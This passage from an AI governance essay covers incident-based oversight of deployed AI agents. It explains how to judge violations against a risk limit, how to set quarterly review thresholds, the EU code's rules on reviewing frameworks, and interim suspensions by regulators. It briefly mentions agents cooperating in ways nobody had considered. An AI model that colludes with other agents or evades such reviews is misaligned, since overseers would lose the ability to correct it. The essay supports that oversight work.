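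Incidents are harder to interpret, because an agent that exactly meets a limit of one violation in ten years will probably still commit one in any given decade. A company that tightened the limit after every violation would often be tightening it for an agent that had met it. The company should first find out what caused the violation. If its risk model already includes that cause at about the right rate, the violation is weak evidence against the limit. If agents have cooperated in a way that nobody had considered, the company has good reason to doubt its estimates and perhaps to suspend the agent.

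When violations are more common, the company can use a count to trigger a review. Suppose the account agent may commit ten violations a year, or 2.5 in an average quarter, and the company orders a review after any quarter with six or more. If violations are independent, an agent exactly at its limit will cause a false alarm about once every six years. If its violation rate triples, there is a 76% chance that the first quarter will trigger a review and a 94% chance that at least one of the first two will. The company should choose the threshold in advance, because managers will be tempted to explain away a bad quarter.

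The EU code requires companies to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. They must also update their report on a model if something undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new ability. Because the company initially decides whether this has happened, it could describe a substantial change as a routine update. A better rule would require new tests after any change to the model, its tools or its permissions, with smaller tests for smaller changes.

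Public authorities need a way to act before a review is complete. After a serious incident, a regulator could suspend an agent's riskiest permissions or impose a stricter interim limit while investigators look for the cause. Australia's experience suggests that an interim limit should have an end date, and that anyone who wants to extend it should have to justify the number again.
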